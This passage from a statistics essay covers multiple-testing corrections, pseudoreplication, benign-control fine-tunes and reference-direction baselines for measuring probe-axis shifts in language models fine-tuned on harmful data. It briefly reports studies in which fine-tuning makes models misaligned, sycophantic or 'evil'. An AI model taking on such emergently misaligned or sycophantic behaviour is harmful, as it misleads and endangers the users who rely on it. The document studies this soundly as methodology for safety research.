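This reasoning is sound as long as nobody makes claims about single targets. It is harder to apply when results point in different directions. One model named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on data meant to make it favour them. Without a correction, these reversals may be chance findings among many targets, and so may the striking successes. The broad claim also needs its own test, for example of the average effect over all animals. Because van der Weijden and colleagues chose the actors and politicians partly by their own judgement, a good average for this set might not hold for other sets.

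### When many teams probe the same models

Researchers who create misaligned fine-tuned models often publish the weights, so other teams can probe the models without training them. Suppose ten teams each test one planned axis on the same published models at the 0.05 level, and fine-tuning did not shift the models along any of those axes. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one team reports a false positive is about 40%. Each paper contains only one test, so no team has anything to correct for within its own paper.

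Reuse also makes agreement between papers weaker evidence. Suppose the 12 harmful training runs shifted up the sycophancy axis by chance. Every team that measures sycophancy in those models will find the same shift, even with its own prompts and its own version of the axis. Five papers might then seem to confirm one another, although they all measured the same chance shift.

Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, describe this problem for public datasets in general. When researchers correct only within their own papers, false positives accumulate as more people analyse the data. Thompson and colleagues consider procedures that correct across papers, in the order in which the tests take place. One way is to give the dataset a fixed error budget. The $k$-th test gets its own level $\alpha_k$, and all the levels together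 never exceed $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \le \alpha$$

With $\alpha_k = 0.05/(k(k+1))$, for example, the first team tests at 0.025, the second at 0.0083 and the tenth at 0.00045. If the tenth team wants to test 40 axes, it has to divide its 0.00045 among them, which leaves about 0.00001 per axis. Some variants return part of the error budget after each significant result, but they give a weaker guarantee.

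The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of tests within a single system, as in Leong's monitor. One version starts a new test at every time step and divides the error level among the 50 tests running at once. This limits false alarms for at most the first 50 steps, because each later step adds another test that could raise one. Leong notes that a longer guarantee would require dividing the error level across all starting times or calibrating the threshold for the whole monitoring period.

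For published models, a budget is hard to run. Someone would have to register every test, including unpublished ones, and teams that arrive late would get very strict thresholds for no scientific reason. Thompson and colleagues describe a conflict between open access, a stable rate of false positives, and the incentive to share data.

Preregistration, a dated public plan written before the results are known, lets readers compare the planned tests with the reported ones. Leong planned 3,600 combinations of classifier, change, seed and other settings, ran 800 of them, and lists the differences from the plan. Later experiments used between 6% and 75% of their planned sample sizes, so Leong calls them exploratory. Readers can also see from the plan that the eight highlighted comparisons came later. But preregistration can't reduce the number of teams, so the risk would still be 40% if the ten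 teams above had each preregistered their single axis.

A team doesn't have to correct for its earlier search if it tests the result on new training runs. It can search all 1,200 readings on published models, choose one axis and one setting, and write them down. It then trains 12 new pairs with new seeds and performs one test at 0.05. The search can't have exploited chance features of runs that didn't exist yet. Testing new prompts on the old models isn't enough, because the chance features of the old runs would still be there.

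The new runs have to vary whatever the claim generalizes over. Van der Weijden and colleagues changed only the seed between their five runs, which tests whether a result holds for other seeds with the same dataset. To claim that harmful medical advice in general makes models more sycophantic, the team also needs new examples of such advice. If it publishes the 24 new models, anyone can use them as a fresh test, but only for claims they fixed before measuring the models.

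## What an axis shift must be compared with

A correction for multiple tests changes how small a p-value must be to count as significant. It assumes that the p-values are valid, meaning that an axis with no true shift gives a p-value of 0.05 or lower in at most 5% of experiments. If the p-values are too small, the corrected results are unreliable even if the team counted every test in the family.

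P-values often come out too small because the team compared the shift with the wrong thing. "Did fine-tuning move the model along the sycophancy axis?" can mean whether the same training recipe would shift the model along this axis again with new seeds, which the team has to test by comparing training runs. It can also mean whether this particular model moved further along the sycophancy axis than along other directions. To test that, the team must measure the same model on a reference family, which is a set of random or rebuilt directions.

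In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) uses both kinds of test and states where each is used. To see whether a probe's direction is especially important to a model, Jiang compares the damage from deleting it with the damage from deleting random directions in the same layer of the same model. To see whether a component of the Mamba architecture matters for a task, Jiang trains models with and without it, using four to eight seeds per version, and compares the two groups.

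### Prompts are not training runs

Suppose the team had trained only one pair of models and measured both on 1,000 prompts. The 1,000 differences on the sycophancy axis would not be independent, because they would all come from the same two models. If the harmful run ended up high on sycophancy because of its seed, it would score higher than the other run on most of the prompts.

Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication: counting observations as independent when they are not. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes a network simulation that records the delays of a million packets in a single run. With $n$ = 1,000,000 the standard error is tiny, but the researcher has only "one experimental unit, observed a million times". Krishnamachari recommends reducing each run to one number and doing the statistics on those numbers. The differences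 $D_{ij}$ in the running example already have this form.

Narrow fine-tuning may make the problem worse, because it displaces a model's activations in a similar way on very different texts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on 10,000 samples of unrelated text. The average displacement over the first few tokens was often enough to reveal what a model had been trained on. Amplifying it in a model trained on risky financial advice made the model give investment tips when asked for a joke about a barista. Adding prompts therefore probably just measures much the same displacement more precisely.

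If each of $n$ pairs gets its own $m$ prompts, the variance of the average difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{D}_j) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{nm}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between pairs of training runs and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation between prompts within a pair. More prompts shrink only the second term. A test across the prompts of one pair leaves out the first term altogether.

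In the running example, suppose $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is 20, measured as a percentage of the base model's activation length. With 1,000 prompts, the prompt-level standard error for one pair is $20/\sqrt{1000} = 0.63$. The first pair's sycophancy difference is 11, so a team that had trained only that pair would get a test statistic of about 17. A team that had trained only the second pair, whose difference is −4, would get about −6. Both teams would report very strong evidence about the same recipe, but in opposite directions. A Bonferroni correction for 40 axes requires a cut-off of 3.23, which 11 of the 12 pairs would pass, two of them with a negative shift. The test on the 12 averages gives a $t$ of only 2.64.

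The prompt-level test shows whether one model's axis readings are higher than the other's on prompts of this kind, which may be what someone needs to know when deciding whether to deploy one of them.

Changing only the seed can change a model's score a lot. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek and compared many datasets and recipes by test score. When they retrained one configuration with different seeds, the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. They found the variation between runs to be about twice as large as the usual error bar, which reflects only which questions happened to be in the test. If that ratio holds for the standard deviations, the true standard error of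 one run's score is $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.2$ times the usual one.

They calculate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per condition, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Three runs are also too few to estimate the noise precisely. The 95% interval for its standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Other measurements are much more stable. In the same three runs, the typical length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026), which is closer to a probe-axis study, fine-tuned a Llama model three times on each of two datasets and computed a bias score from its hidden states. The averages were 0.270 and −0.112, with standard deviations across seeds of only 0.013 and 0.024, so seed noise is unlikely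 to explain the gap. Probe axes could resemble either the stable or the unstable measurements, and the team can't tell which without repeating the training. Few researchers do this, because fine-tuning large models is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out.

### What a halved standard error does to 40 axes

Counting checkpoints (snapshots of the model) as independent samples is a less obvious form of pseudoreplication than counting prompts. A team might save four checkpoints near the end of each run and count 48 pairs instead of 12. If the checkpoints of a run are nearly identical, this makes the standard error about half its true size, because $\sqrt{48/12} = 2$. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) avoids the mistake by treating the training run as the unit of replication and its checkpoints as repeated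 measurements.

Halving the standard error doubles the test statistic. An axis then passes the cut-off of 3.23 when its correct value is only 1.61. Under the normal distribution, an axis with no true shift exceeds 1.61 in either direction about 11% of the time. With 40 independent axes,

$$\text{FWER} = 1 - (1 - 0.107)^{40} \approx 0.99$$

The team is almost certain to get at least one false positive, and will get about four on average, although it believes the chance of getting any is 5%.

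| Standard error used, as a share of the true one | Effective cut-off | False positives per axis | FWER for 40 independent axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.23 | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| Nine tenths | 2.90 | 0.4% | 0.14 |
| Three quarters | 2.42 | 1.5% | 0.46 |
| Half | 1.61 | 11% | 0.99 |

A standard error that is too small inflates the false-positive rate by a larger factor at strict thresholds than at lenient ones. In a single test at the 0.05 level, halving the standard error raises the rate from 5% to 33%, a factor of between six and seven. At the corrected threshold, it raises the rate from 0.125% to 11%, a factor of about 85. A stricter correction therefore offers little protection against standard errors that are too small.

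### A benign fine-tune as the control

Even if the team has enough runs and treats each run as the unit of analysis, comparing the harmful models only with the base model cannot show that the harmful content caused a shift. Training on harmless data moves models too, so a significant shift would show only that this recipe moves the axis.

In *DataShield* (2026), fine-tuning Llama3-8B on benign instructions raised its activation readings on harmful prompts along two directions much like probe axes, one for perceived harmfulness and one for compliance. Harmless training data can also change behaviour. In *Position* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and, separately, on toilet-themed text. Neither dataset was harmful, but 5.88% and 4.52% of the models' coherent answers, respectively, counted as misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues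 recommend that researchers add negative controls of this kind before attributing a change to a specific cause.

The choice of control can also change the estimated size of an effect. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths solutions written by a model with a favourite animal, and trained controls on solutions from a model without one. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probability of naming the animal rose by 1.03 percentage points after the biased training and fell by 0.75 after the control training, on average over several animals. The estimated effect is therefore 1.03 points relative to the original model and 1.78 relative to the control, although both changes have wide error bars. Under control training, the probability varied more for some animals than for others, depending strongly on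 how likely the original model was to name the animal. By analogy, the team should measure drift in its benign models on all 40 axes instead of assuming the same level for each.

Comparing a result only with random directions can be badly misleading. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) computed how the first training step would change a model's parameters, and then the cosine between that change and the one that most increases the model's preference for misaligned answers. The cosine was 0.0192 for insecure code, 0.0000029 for a random change, and 0.0233 for ordinary harmless chat. Because harmless chat scored even higher than insecure code, the gap between insecure code and the random change is not strong evidence against insecure code.

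Nadaf found an effect of intent only by comparing the insecure code with the same code presented as educational material. The difference had the expected sign for 69% of 75 prompt groups and was about 7% as large as what the two conditions had in common. So a control should match the harmful data in everything except the harm. The team's benign dataset meets this condition, so comparing against it should cancel most of the movement towards medical content.

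The benign recipe also needs repeated runs. If the team trained a single benign model and subtracted its reading from those of all 12 harmful models, that model's chance deviation would enter all 12 differences. The paired t-test would not account for this shared error. If both recipes vary equally between seeds and the runs are independent, the true standard error would be $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.6$ times the calculated one.

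Subtracting a control removes any shift that harmful and benign training share. If both moved the models 8 units up the sycophancy axis, the difference would be zero, but every fine-tuned model would still score higher than the base model. For a company releasing one of these models, the shift from the base may matter more than its cause. The team can report both comparisons if it labels each one and counts both sets of tests whenever either could have produced the claim.

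### Comparing a named axis with other directions

To test whether one model moved unusually far along the sycophancy axis, the team measures the same model's shift along $N$ reference directions and counts how many give a shift at least as large. The p-value from this count is valid if, under the null hypothesis, the sycophancy axis is interchangeable with the reference directions, so the choice of reference directions determines what a significant result means.

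Isotropic directions, which are equally likely to point anywhere, are the simplest baseline for an axis shift and the easiest to exceed. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 4,096 dimensions that is 0.016, so the shift along a random direction is typically less than 2% of a model's total displacement. A 6% shift along an axis would exceed nearly all of these random shifts. But activations vary much more along some directions than others, and an axis made from real text tends to lie along those with the most variation. Shifts along many such axes could therefore exceed those along isotropic directions, whatever concepts the axes represent.

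Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured how much the choice of reference family matters. They tested steering, so their results apply to axis shifts only by analogy. They compared a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic with 320 directions from each of three families. They scaled every direction to change the model's output on neutral prompts by about the same amount.

Directions in the isotropic family share only their scale with the real direction. The principal-component family consists of random directions within the eight dimensions along which activations vary most. Directions in the sign-randomised family are built from the real direction's original pairs of contrasting texts, but a coin flip determines which text in each pair counts as positive.

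| Reference family | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction | 95th percentile of the effect (real direction: 4.23) | Directions with at least the real effect | Adjusted p-value | Average effect at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | Passed |
| Principal-component | 0.338 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | Passed |
| Sign-randomised | 0.577 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | Failed |

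Luo and colleagues also planned a stricter comparison of the items on which steering worked worst. The real direction failed this comparison against all three families, so the preregistered test was negative overall. They don't take this as evidence that the direction has no effect, partly because they hadn't established how sensitive the stricter comparison was.

The cosines help explain the failure in the last row. About a quarter of the sign-randomised directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction, and the four that matched its effect all had cosines above 0.80, so they were close to being copies of it. If all the text pairs differed in exactly the same direction, randomly flipping the signs of the differences would make them partly cancel, but the remainder would still point along that direction or directly opposite to it, and rescaling would restore its length. Real pairs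 agree only partly, so the cosines spread out. According to Luo and colleagues, the spread depends on how much of each pair's difference lies along the average direction, and adding more pairs does not automatically reduce it.

The same geometry applies to shifts, because the cosines depend only on how researchers construct the directions. A reference direction with a cosine of 0.9 to the sycophancy axis picks up 90% of any shift along that axis, plus a contribution from movement in other directions. A real shift could then fail the test because researchers compared it with shifts along directions nearly identical to its own axis. A cosine of −0.9 causes the same problem if they ignore the sign of the shift. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines along with the p-value, which requires no further model runs.

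Researchers have built demanding reference families in other ways. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, made 40 "random-difference" directions by averaging the activation differences between 30 randomly paired texts. These directions, which they call their most stringent baseline, follow the natural variation of the activations but represent no shared concept. Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 along which activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, checked the overlap between shifts on training and evaluation prompts against random vectors and ordinary activations.

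Directions rebuilt from shuffled labels don't always behave like the original. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that neither random directions nor directions built from shuffled labels changed the traits in steering experiments at five OLMo-3 checkpoints, with three seeds each. I therefore expect the right reference family for 40 probe axes to depend on how the team built them. Random-difference directions seem a sensible default because they provide a stricter comparison than isotropic ones and don't reuse the axis's own text pairs.

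Whatever the family, the result describes only the models that the team read. In the running example, the second pair moved −4 on sycophancy. That shift might well be larger in magnitude than the shift along every reference direction, even though the recipe usually moves sycophancy the other way. To make a claim about the recipe, the team can compute how much further sycophancy moved than the typical reference direction within each pair, and then test those 12 numbers.

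### The smallest p-value a design can give

Tests that count outcomes can't produce arbitrarily small p-values. If $b$ of the $N$ reference directions moved at least as far as the named axis, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{N+1}$$

The 1 added to both the numerator and denominator of $p$ counts the named axis itself as one of the $N+1$ directions, so $p$ can't fall below $1/(N+1)$ even if the axis beats every reference direction. With 40 axes, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00125, or 1/800, so the team needs at least 799 reference directions. With exactly 799, the named axis fails if even one of them matches it. With 7,999, it can still pass if up to nine match it. Reading another direction takes only a dot product, so there is little reason to stop at 799.

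Jiang compared each probe direction with 500 random ones, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/501, or about 0.002. That was small enough for the eight main tests, whose p-values were all at most 0.02 after Holm's correction. With 40 axes, the same design could never give a significant result after a Bonferroni correction, because the smallest possible corrected p-value would be 40/501, or about 0.08, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Luo and colleagues had the same problem in an early screen with 100 directions per family. The smallest possible adjusted p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so no result could have been significant at their 0.01 level. They later used 320 directions.

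The number of training runs also limits how small the p-value can be, and this limit is much more expensive to lower. In the sign-flip test that Mao and colleagues used, the smallest possible two-sided p-value for $n$ pairs is $2/2^n$, because two of the $2^n$ sign patterns, all positive and all negative, are the most extreme.

| Design | Smallest p-value | Most tests it can support at 0.05 under Bonferroni |
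|---|---|---|
| 5 pairs of training runs | 0.0625 | None |
| 6 pairs | 0.031 | 1 |
| 10 pairs | 0.0020 | 25 |
| 11 pairs | 0.00098 | 51 |
| 200 reference directions | 0.0050 | 10 |
| 500 reference directions | 0.0020 | 25 |
| 799 reference directions | 0.00125 | 40 |

With five pairs, a sign-flip test can't reach p = 0.05 even for a single axis, and testing 40 axes requires at least 11 pairs. The team's 12 pairs are just enough, but an axis passes only if all 12 differences have the same sign, or if the single exception is the smallest of them. The sycophancy axis has three negative differences, so it doesn't pass. Its sign-flip p-value is 0.029, close to the 0.023 from the t-test.

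The two sets of three runs in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* give a t statistic of about 24 and a p-value well below 0.001. A permutation test that reassigns the six runs to the two datasets has only 20 possible arrangements, so its two-sided p-value can't go below 0.1. A t-test has no such floor because it assumes a normal distribution. Its exact p-value depends on that assumption, which three runs per dataset are too few to check, but the gap between the two sets is so large that seed noise is still an unlikely explanation.

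With few pairs, drawing more random sign patterns doesn't lower the smallest p-value a test can reach, because the number of distinct patterns stays the same. A p-value at this floor is best read as an upper limit. Nadaf notes that a value of 0.0001 from 10,000 permutations is the resolution of the test and not an estimate. Max-T tests, which compare each axis with the largest statistic over all axes, avoid multiplying the floor by 40 but still can't go below it.

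## What a single-axis result can support after Bonferroni or Holm correction

Suppose the team in the running example has 40 valid p-values, one per axis, and has counted every test it ran. It still needs a rule for deciding which axes it can name in a claim. The simplest rule is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests, $m$. For 40 axes the threshold is 0.00125, and the p-value for sycophancy, 0.023, is above it.

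### Bonferroni and Šidák

The Bonferroni correction rests on the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The sum counts an experiment twice if two of the events happen in it, so it can be too large but never too small. Let $I_0$ be the set of true null hypotheses and $m_0$ their number. A false positive occurs when one of their p-values falls at or below the threshold, so

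$$\text{FWER} = P\Big(\bigcup_{j \in I_0}\{p_j \le \tfrac{\alpha}{m}\}\Big) \le \sum_{j \in I_0} P\big(p_j \le \tfrac{\alpha}{m}\big) \le m_0\,\frac{\alpha}{m} \le \alpha$$

The proof doesn't require independent tests, so it applies even though all 40 readings come from the same 24 models. It also works for any set $I_0$, so the control is strong. The sum in the middle is the expected number of false positives, which is therefore also at most 0.05.

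Many papers report adjusted p-values instead of a stricter threshold. For Bonferroni, the adjusted p-value is the original p-value times $m$, capped at 1. The sycophancy axis has an adjusted p-value of 40 × 0.023 = 0.92, which the team can compare directly with 0.05.

With 12 pairs of training runs, the correction raises the cut-off for $t$ from 2.20 to about 4.30. With a very large number of pairs, the cut-off would rise only from 1.96 to 3.23. The difference comes from the heavy tails of the t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom. The same correction therefore raises the cut-off more in small studies, and their p-values depend more on the assumption that the differences are roughly normal.

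If the tests are independent, the team can find the exact threshold by setting the FWER formula for independent tests equal to $\alpha$ and solving for the level $a$ of each test. This is the Šidák correction:

$$1-(1-a)^m = \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/m}$$

For 40 axes, the Šidák correction gives a per-test threshold of 0.00128, compared with 0.00125 for Bonferroni. With the Šidák threshold, the true family-wise error rate (FWER) is below 5% if false positives tend to occur together, but it can exceed 5% if one false positive makes others less likely. Even then, the union bound limits it to 40 × 0.00128, or about 5.1%. The choice between the two corrections therefore rarely matters in practice, and Bonferroni has the simpler guarantee.

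### Holm's procedure

Bonferroni is wasteful when many axes really moved. If 20 of the 40 null hypotheses are false, only the other 20 can produce a false positive, and the bound above is 2.5% instead of 5%. Holm's procedure recovers some of this unused error budget:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
2. Compare $p_{(1)}$ with $\alpha/m$. If it is larger, stop and reject nothing.
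3. Otherwise reject that hypothesis and compare $p_{(2)}$ with $\alpha/(m-1)$, then $p_{(3)}$ with $\alpha/(m-2)$, and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and keep that null hypothesis and all later ones.

For 40 axes, the thresholds are 0.00125, 0.00128, 0.00132 and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest p-value.

To see why the FWER is at most $\alpha$, suppose the team rejects at least one true null hypothesis, the first at step $k$. The $k-1$ hypotheses rejected earlier were all false, and only $m-m_0$ are false, so $k-1 \le m-m_0$. The threshold at step $k$ is therefore at most $\alpha/m_0$, so a false positive requires at least one of the $m_0$ true null hypotheses to have a p-value of $\alpha/m_0$ or less. By the union bound, the probability of that is at most $m_0 \times \alpha/m_0 = \alpha$, again without assuming independence.

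Holm rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects, because it tests p-values from smallest to largest and none of its thresholds is below $\alpha/m$. The gain is small unless many axes pass. With 40 axes, the threshold starts at 0.00125, rises to 0.00143 after five rejections, and doubles only after 20. A team that wants to control the FWER has little reason to prefer Bonferroni, except that it also limits the expected number of false positives and gives simple confidence intervals.

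### Benjamini–Hochberg

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also starts from the sorted p-values, but it looks for the largest $k$ with

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

and rejects the $k$ hypotheses with the smallest p-values. The thresholds for 40 axes are 0.00125, 0.0025, 0.00375 and so on. They grow much faster than Holm's, and an axis can pass even if its p-value is above its own threshold, as long as a later one in the list is below.

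Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure controls the false discovery rate (FDR) if the tests are independent, and the guarantee also holds under some kinds of dependence, but not all. The team can use a list from any method that controls only the FDR to choose which axes to follow up, but not to show that each axis on it is a true positive.

### Fifteen steering vectors on one model

Published p-values show how much the choice of procedure can matter. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* extracted a direction for "evil" from each of 15 pretraining snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, then used each direction to steer the same fine-tuned version of the model. The model wrote ten answers to each of 20 neutral prompts, another language model scored them for evil from 0 to 100, and a permutation test compared steered with unsteered scores across prompts.

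These tests measure the effect of adding a direction, so they are not tests of a shift. But the design resembles the running example in that it tests many directions on the same fine-tuned model. In order of p-value, the 15 results are:

| Rank | Training tokens at extraction | Change in evil score | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 38 billion; 1.25, 2.97, 5.93 and 6.08 trillion | +9.6 to +32.4 | below 0.001 | 0.0033–0.0045 | 0.0033–0.0167 |
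| 6 | 84 billion | +7.1 | 0.002 | 0.0050 | 0.0200 |
| 7 | 29 billion | +11.9 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.0233 |
| 8 | 63 billion | +10.4 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.0267 |
| 9 | 6.03 trillion | +12.4 | 0.014 | 0.0071 | 0.0300 |
| 10 | 42 billion | +7.4 | 0.026 | 0.0083 | 0.0333 |
| 11 | 210 billion | +10.1 | 0.039 | 0.0100 | 0.0367 |
| 12 | 126 billion | +7.1 | 0.040 | 0.0125 | 0.0400 |
| 13 | 415 billion | +7.4 | 0.047 | 0.0167 | 0.0433 |
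| 14 | 21 billion | +2.0 | 0.188 | 0.0250 | 0.0467 |
| 15 | 13 billion | +1.1 | 0.504 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Thirteen results are significant at 0.05 without correction. Six pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/15 = 0.0033. Holm adds the one from 29 billion tokens, whose p-value of 0.004 is below the threshold at the seventh step, and stops at the eighth. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps ten, or possibly twelve. The twelfth p-value is reported as 0.040 and its threshold is exactly 0.04, so the count depends on the unrounded value. If that value is 0.04 or lower, the eleventh result also passes, even though its p-value of 0.039 is above its own threshold.

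The earliest snapshot whose direction works on the fine-tuned model is at 29 billion tokens under Holm and 38 billion under Bonferroni. Both are very early in a training run of about six trillion tokens, so the conclusion that these directions form early does not depend on the choice of correction.

How much a correction removes varies within the same paper. The researchers also steered each OLMo-3 snapshot with its own direction, and repeated the transfer experiment on Apertus-8B, a second open model. The counts for "evil" are:

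| Model that the researchers steered | Uncorrected | Benjamini–Hochberg | Holm | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 after fine-tuning | 13 of 15 | 10 or 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Each OLMo-3 snapshot itself | 14 of 15 | 14 | 13 | 9 |
| Apertus-8B after pretraining | 8 of 15 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

In the second row, Holm keeps four more results than Bonferroni because so many effects are strong. One is from the snapshot at 13 billion tokens, the earliest that gave a usable direction. Its p-value of 0.011 passes Holm's threshold of 0.0125 but is more than three times the Bonferroni threshold. The paper's headline claim, that persona vectors form within about 0.2% of pretraining, refers to this snapshot. If the family were all 58 tests of four traits on these snapshots, the result would fail under Holm too. The claim also has support from the directions for sycophancy and impoliteness, which had an effect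 at the same snapshot, with p-values of 0.005 and 0.010.

The researchers label the p-values in these tables as uncorrected. They applied Benjamini–Hochberg elsewhere, for instance when they compared ways of extracting the "evil" direction, where 11 of 12 steering effects remained significant. Readers can apply their own correction to the individual p-values in the tables, but "below 0.001" is not precise enough for every family of tests. With more than 50 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is itself below 0.001, so readers can't tell which of the results reported as "below 0.001" pass.

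Passing a correction also doesn't show that an effect is large. When the researchers steered a later version of the fine-tuned model with the direction from 13 billion tokens, its evil score rose by 0.01 points out of 100. The p-value was 0.002, which passes Bonferroni for 15 tests. A permutation test can give such a result if only a few prompts' scores changed and all of them rose.

Each of these tests compares prompts on one trained model, so it is evidence about other prompts but not about a newly trained OLMo-3.

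### A test with known answers

Researchers can rarely check whether a corrected test has few false positives, because they don't know which null hypotheses are true. In *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026) built a case where they knew which nulls were true. They wanted to find directions in video models that respond to motion, rather than only to an object's position at each moment.

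Li and colleagues rendered 3,000 short videos of a white ball moving over a grey background. They chose the starting positions, many of them off screen, so that the ball was equally likely to be at any visible place at every moment. A direction that responds only to position then has the same expected reading throughout the video, so its covariance with speed, or with any other property of the motion, averages zero. For each direction, they calculated this covariance in every video and used a t-test to check whether its average across videos differed from zero.

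The test was validated by replacing the model's activations with artificial ones that contained known amounts of motion, position, constant content and noise. Each of 850 directions was tested at a level of 0.05/850, which requires a $t$ above 4.0 or below −4.0. None of the 200 directions without motion passed. When motion made up 0.001% of a direction's squared length, 2 of 20 directions passed. With four times as much motion, all 20 did.

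Finding no false positives among 200 directions is weak evidence that the tests are calibrated. Li and colleagues compared each direction with five properties of the motion, such as speed and acceleration, for 1,000 tests in total. At such a strict significance level, valid tests would produce only about 0.06 false positives on average. Even if false positives were ten times as common as they should be, the chance of seeing none would still be more than half.

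The typical size of the statistics is more informative. For the directions without motion, the largest of the five absolute $t$ values had a median of about 1.5, which is what five independent, valid tests would give. This supports the standard error calculation, but it checks only the middle of the distribution, and the significance threshold is far out in the tail.

The divisor of 850 also leaves out the five properties. If there had been no motion along any of the 850 directions, all 4,250 null hypotheses would have been true, and the union bound would limit the FWER to 25% instead of 5%. Dividing by 4,250 would have restored the 5% limit and raised the cut-off only from about 4.0 to 4.4.

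The researchers then applied the test to real models. None of the 768 coordinate axes passed in DINOv2, which processes each image separately and so cannot represent motion. In the video models, between 29% and 92% of the axes passed. The expected number of false positives per model was about 0.25, so chance can't explain the difference. The test can still produce false positives, despite its name. The proof shows only that the expected covariance of a motionless direction is zero, so in a finite set of videos such a direction can pass by chance, at the rate the threshold allows.

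### The cost in power

A stricter threshold makes the team miss more real shifts. Let $\theta$ be the true shift divided by its standard error and $c$ the cut-off. If the estimate is roughly normal, the probability of detecting a positive shift is

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi(\theta - c)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Power of 80% at $c = 1.96$ requires $\theta = 2.80$. For 40 axes the cut-off is 3.23, and the power falls to $\Phi(-0.43)$, or about one in three.

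More training runs can make up for this. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, and $\theta$ has to grow from 2.80 to 3.23 + 0.84 = 4.07, so the team needs

$$\left(\frac{4.07}{2.80}\right)^2 \approx 2.1$$

times as many. The same calculation for other numbers of axes gives:

| Axes | Bonferroni threshold | Power for a shift that a single test detects 80% of the time | Runs needed to restore 80% | Average overestimate if significant |
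|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% | 1 × | 12% |
| 7 | 0.0071 | 54% | 1.6 × | 26% |
| 40 | 0.00125 | 34% | 2.1 × | 39% |
| 171 | 0.00029 | 21% | 2.5 × | 49% |
| 1,036 | 0.000048 | 10% | 3.1 × | 62% |

The first few additional axes add the most runs per axis. Going from one axis to seven requires 60% more runs. A team with enough runs for 40 axes needs about 45% more to test 1,036, which is 26 times as many axes.

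With only 12 pairs, the normal approximation is too optimistic. If the t-test detects a shift 80% of the time at the 0.05 level, it detects the same shift only about 20% of the time at the corrected cut-off of 4.30, and restoring 80% power takes about 27 pairs. For a true shift of three quarters of the standard deviation of the differences, the correction reduces power from about two-thirds to 12%. If eight of the 40 axes had moved by that much, the team would detect one of them on average.

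### Why surviving estimates are too large

An observed shift is the true shift plus a chance error. When power is low, an axis usually passes the threshold only if the error pushed its estimate away from zero. The estimates that pass are therefore too large on average, even though the average over all experiments, significant or not, is correct. In the normal approximation, the average estimate among positive significant results, in units of the standard error, is

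$$\theta + \frac{\varphi(c-\theta)}{\Phi(\theta-c)}$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The second term is the overestimate. It grows as the cut-off rises, which is why the last column of the table above increases with the number of axes.

In the running example, the standard error for sycophancy is 1.89, so the observed shift would have to be at least 4.30 × 1.89 = 8.1 to pass. If the true shift is 5, any estimate that passes with this standard error will overstate its size by at least 3.1.

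In a small study, an axis can also pass because the standard deviation of its differences happened to be low. With 12 pairs, any axis that passes has an observed shift of at least $4.30/\sqrt{12} = 1.24$ standard deviations. Suppose the true shift is 0.75 standard deviations and the team uses 1.24 to plan a replication with a single test at 0.05. It would train about 8 new pairs, but it needs about 16 for 80% power. The replication would then often fail even though the original finding was correct.

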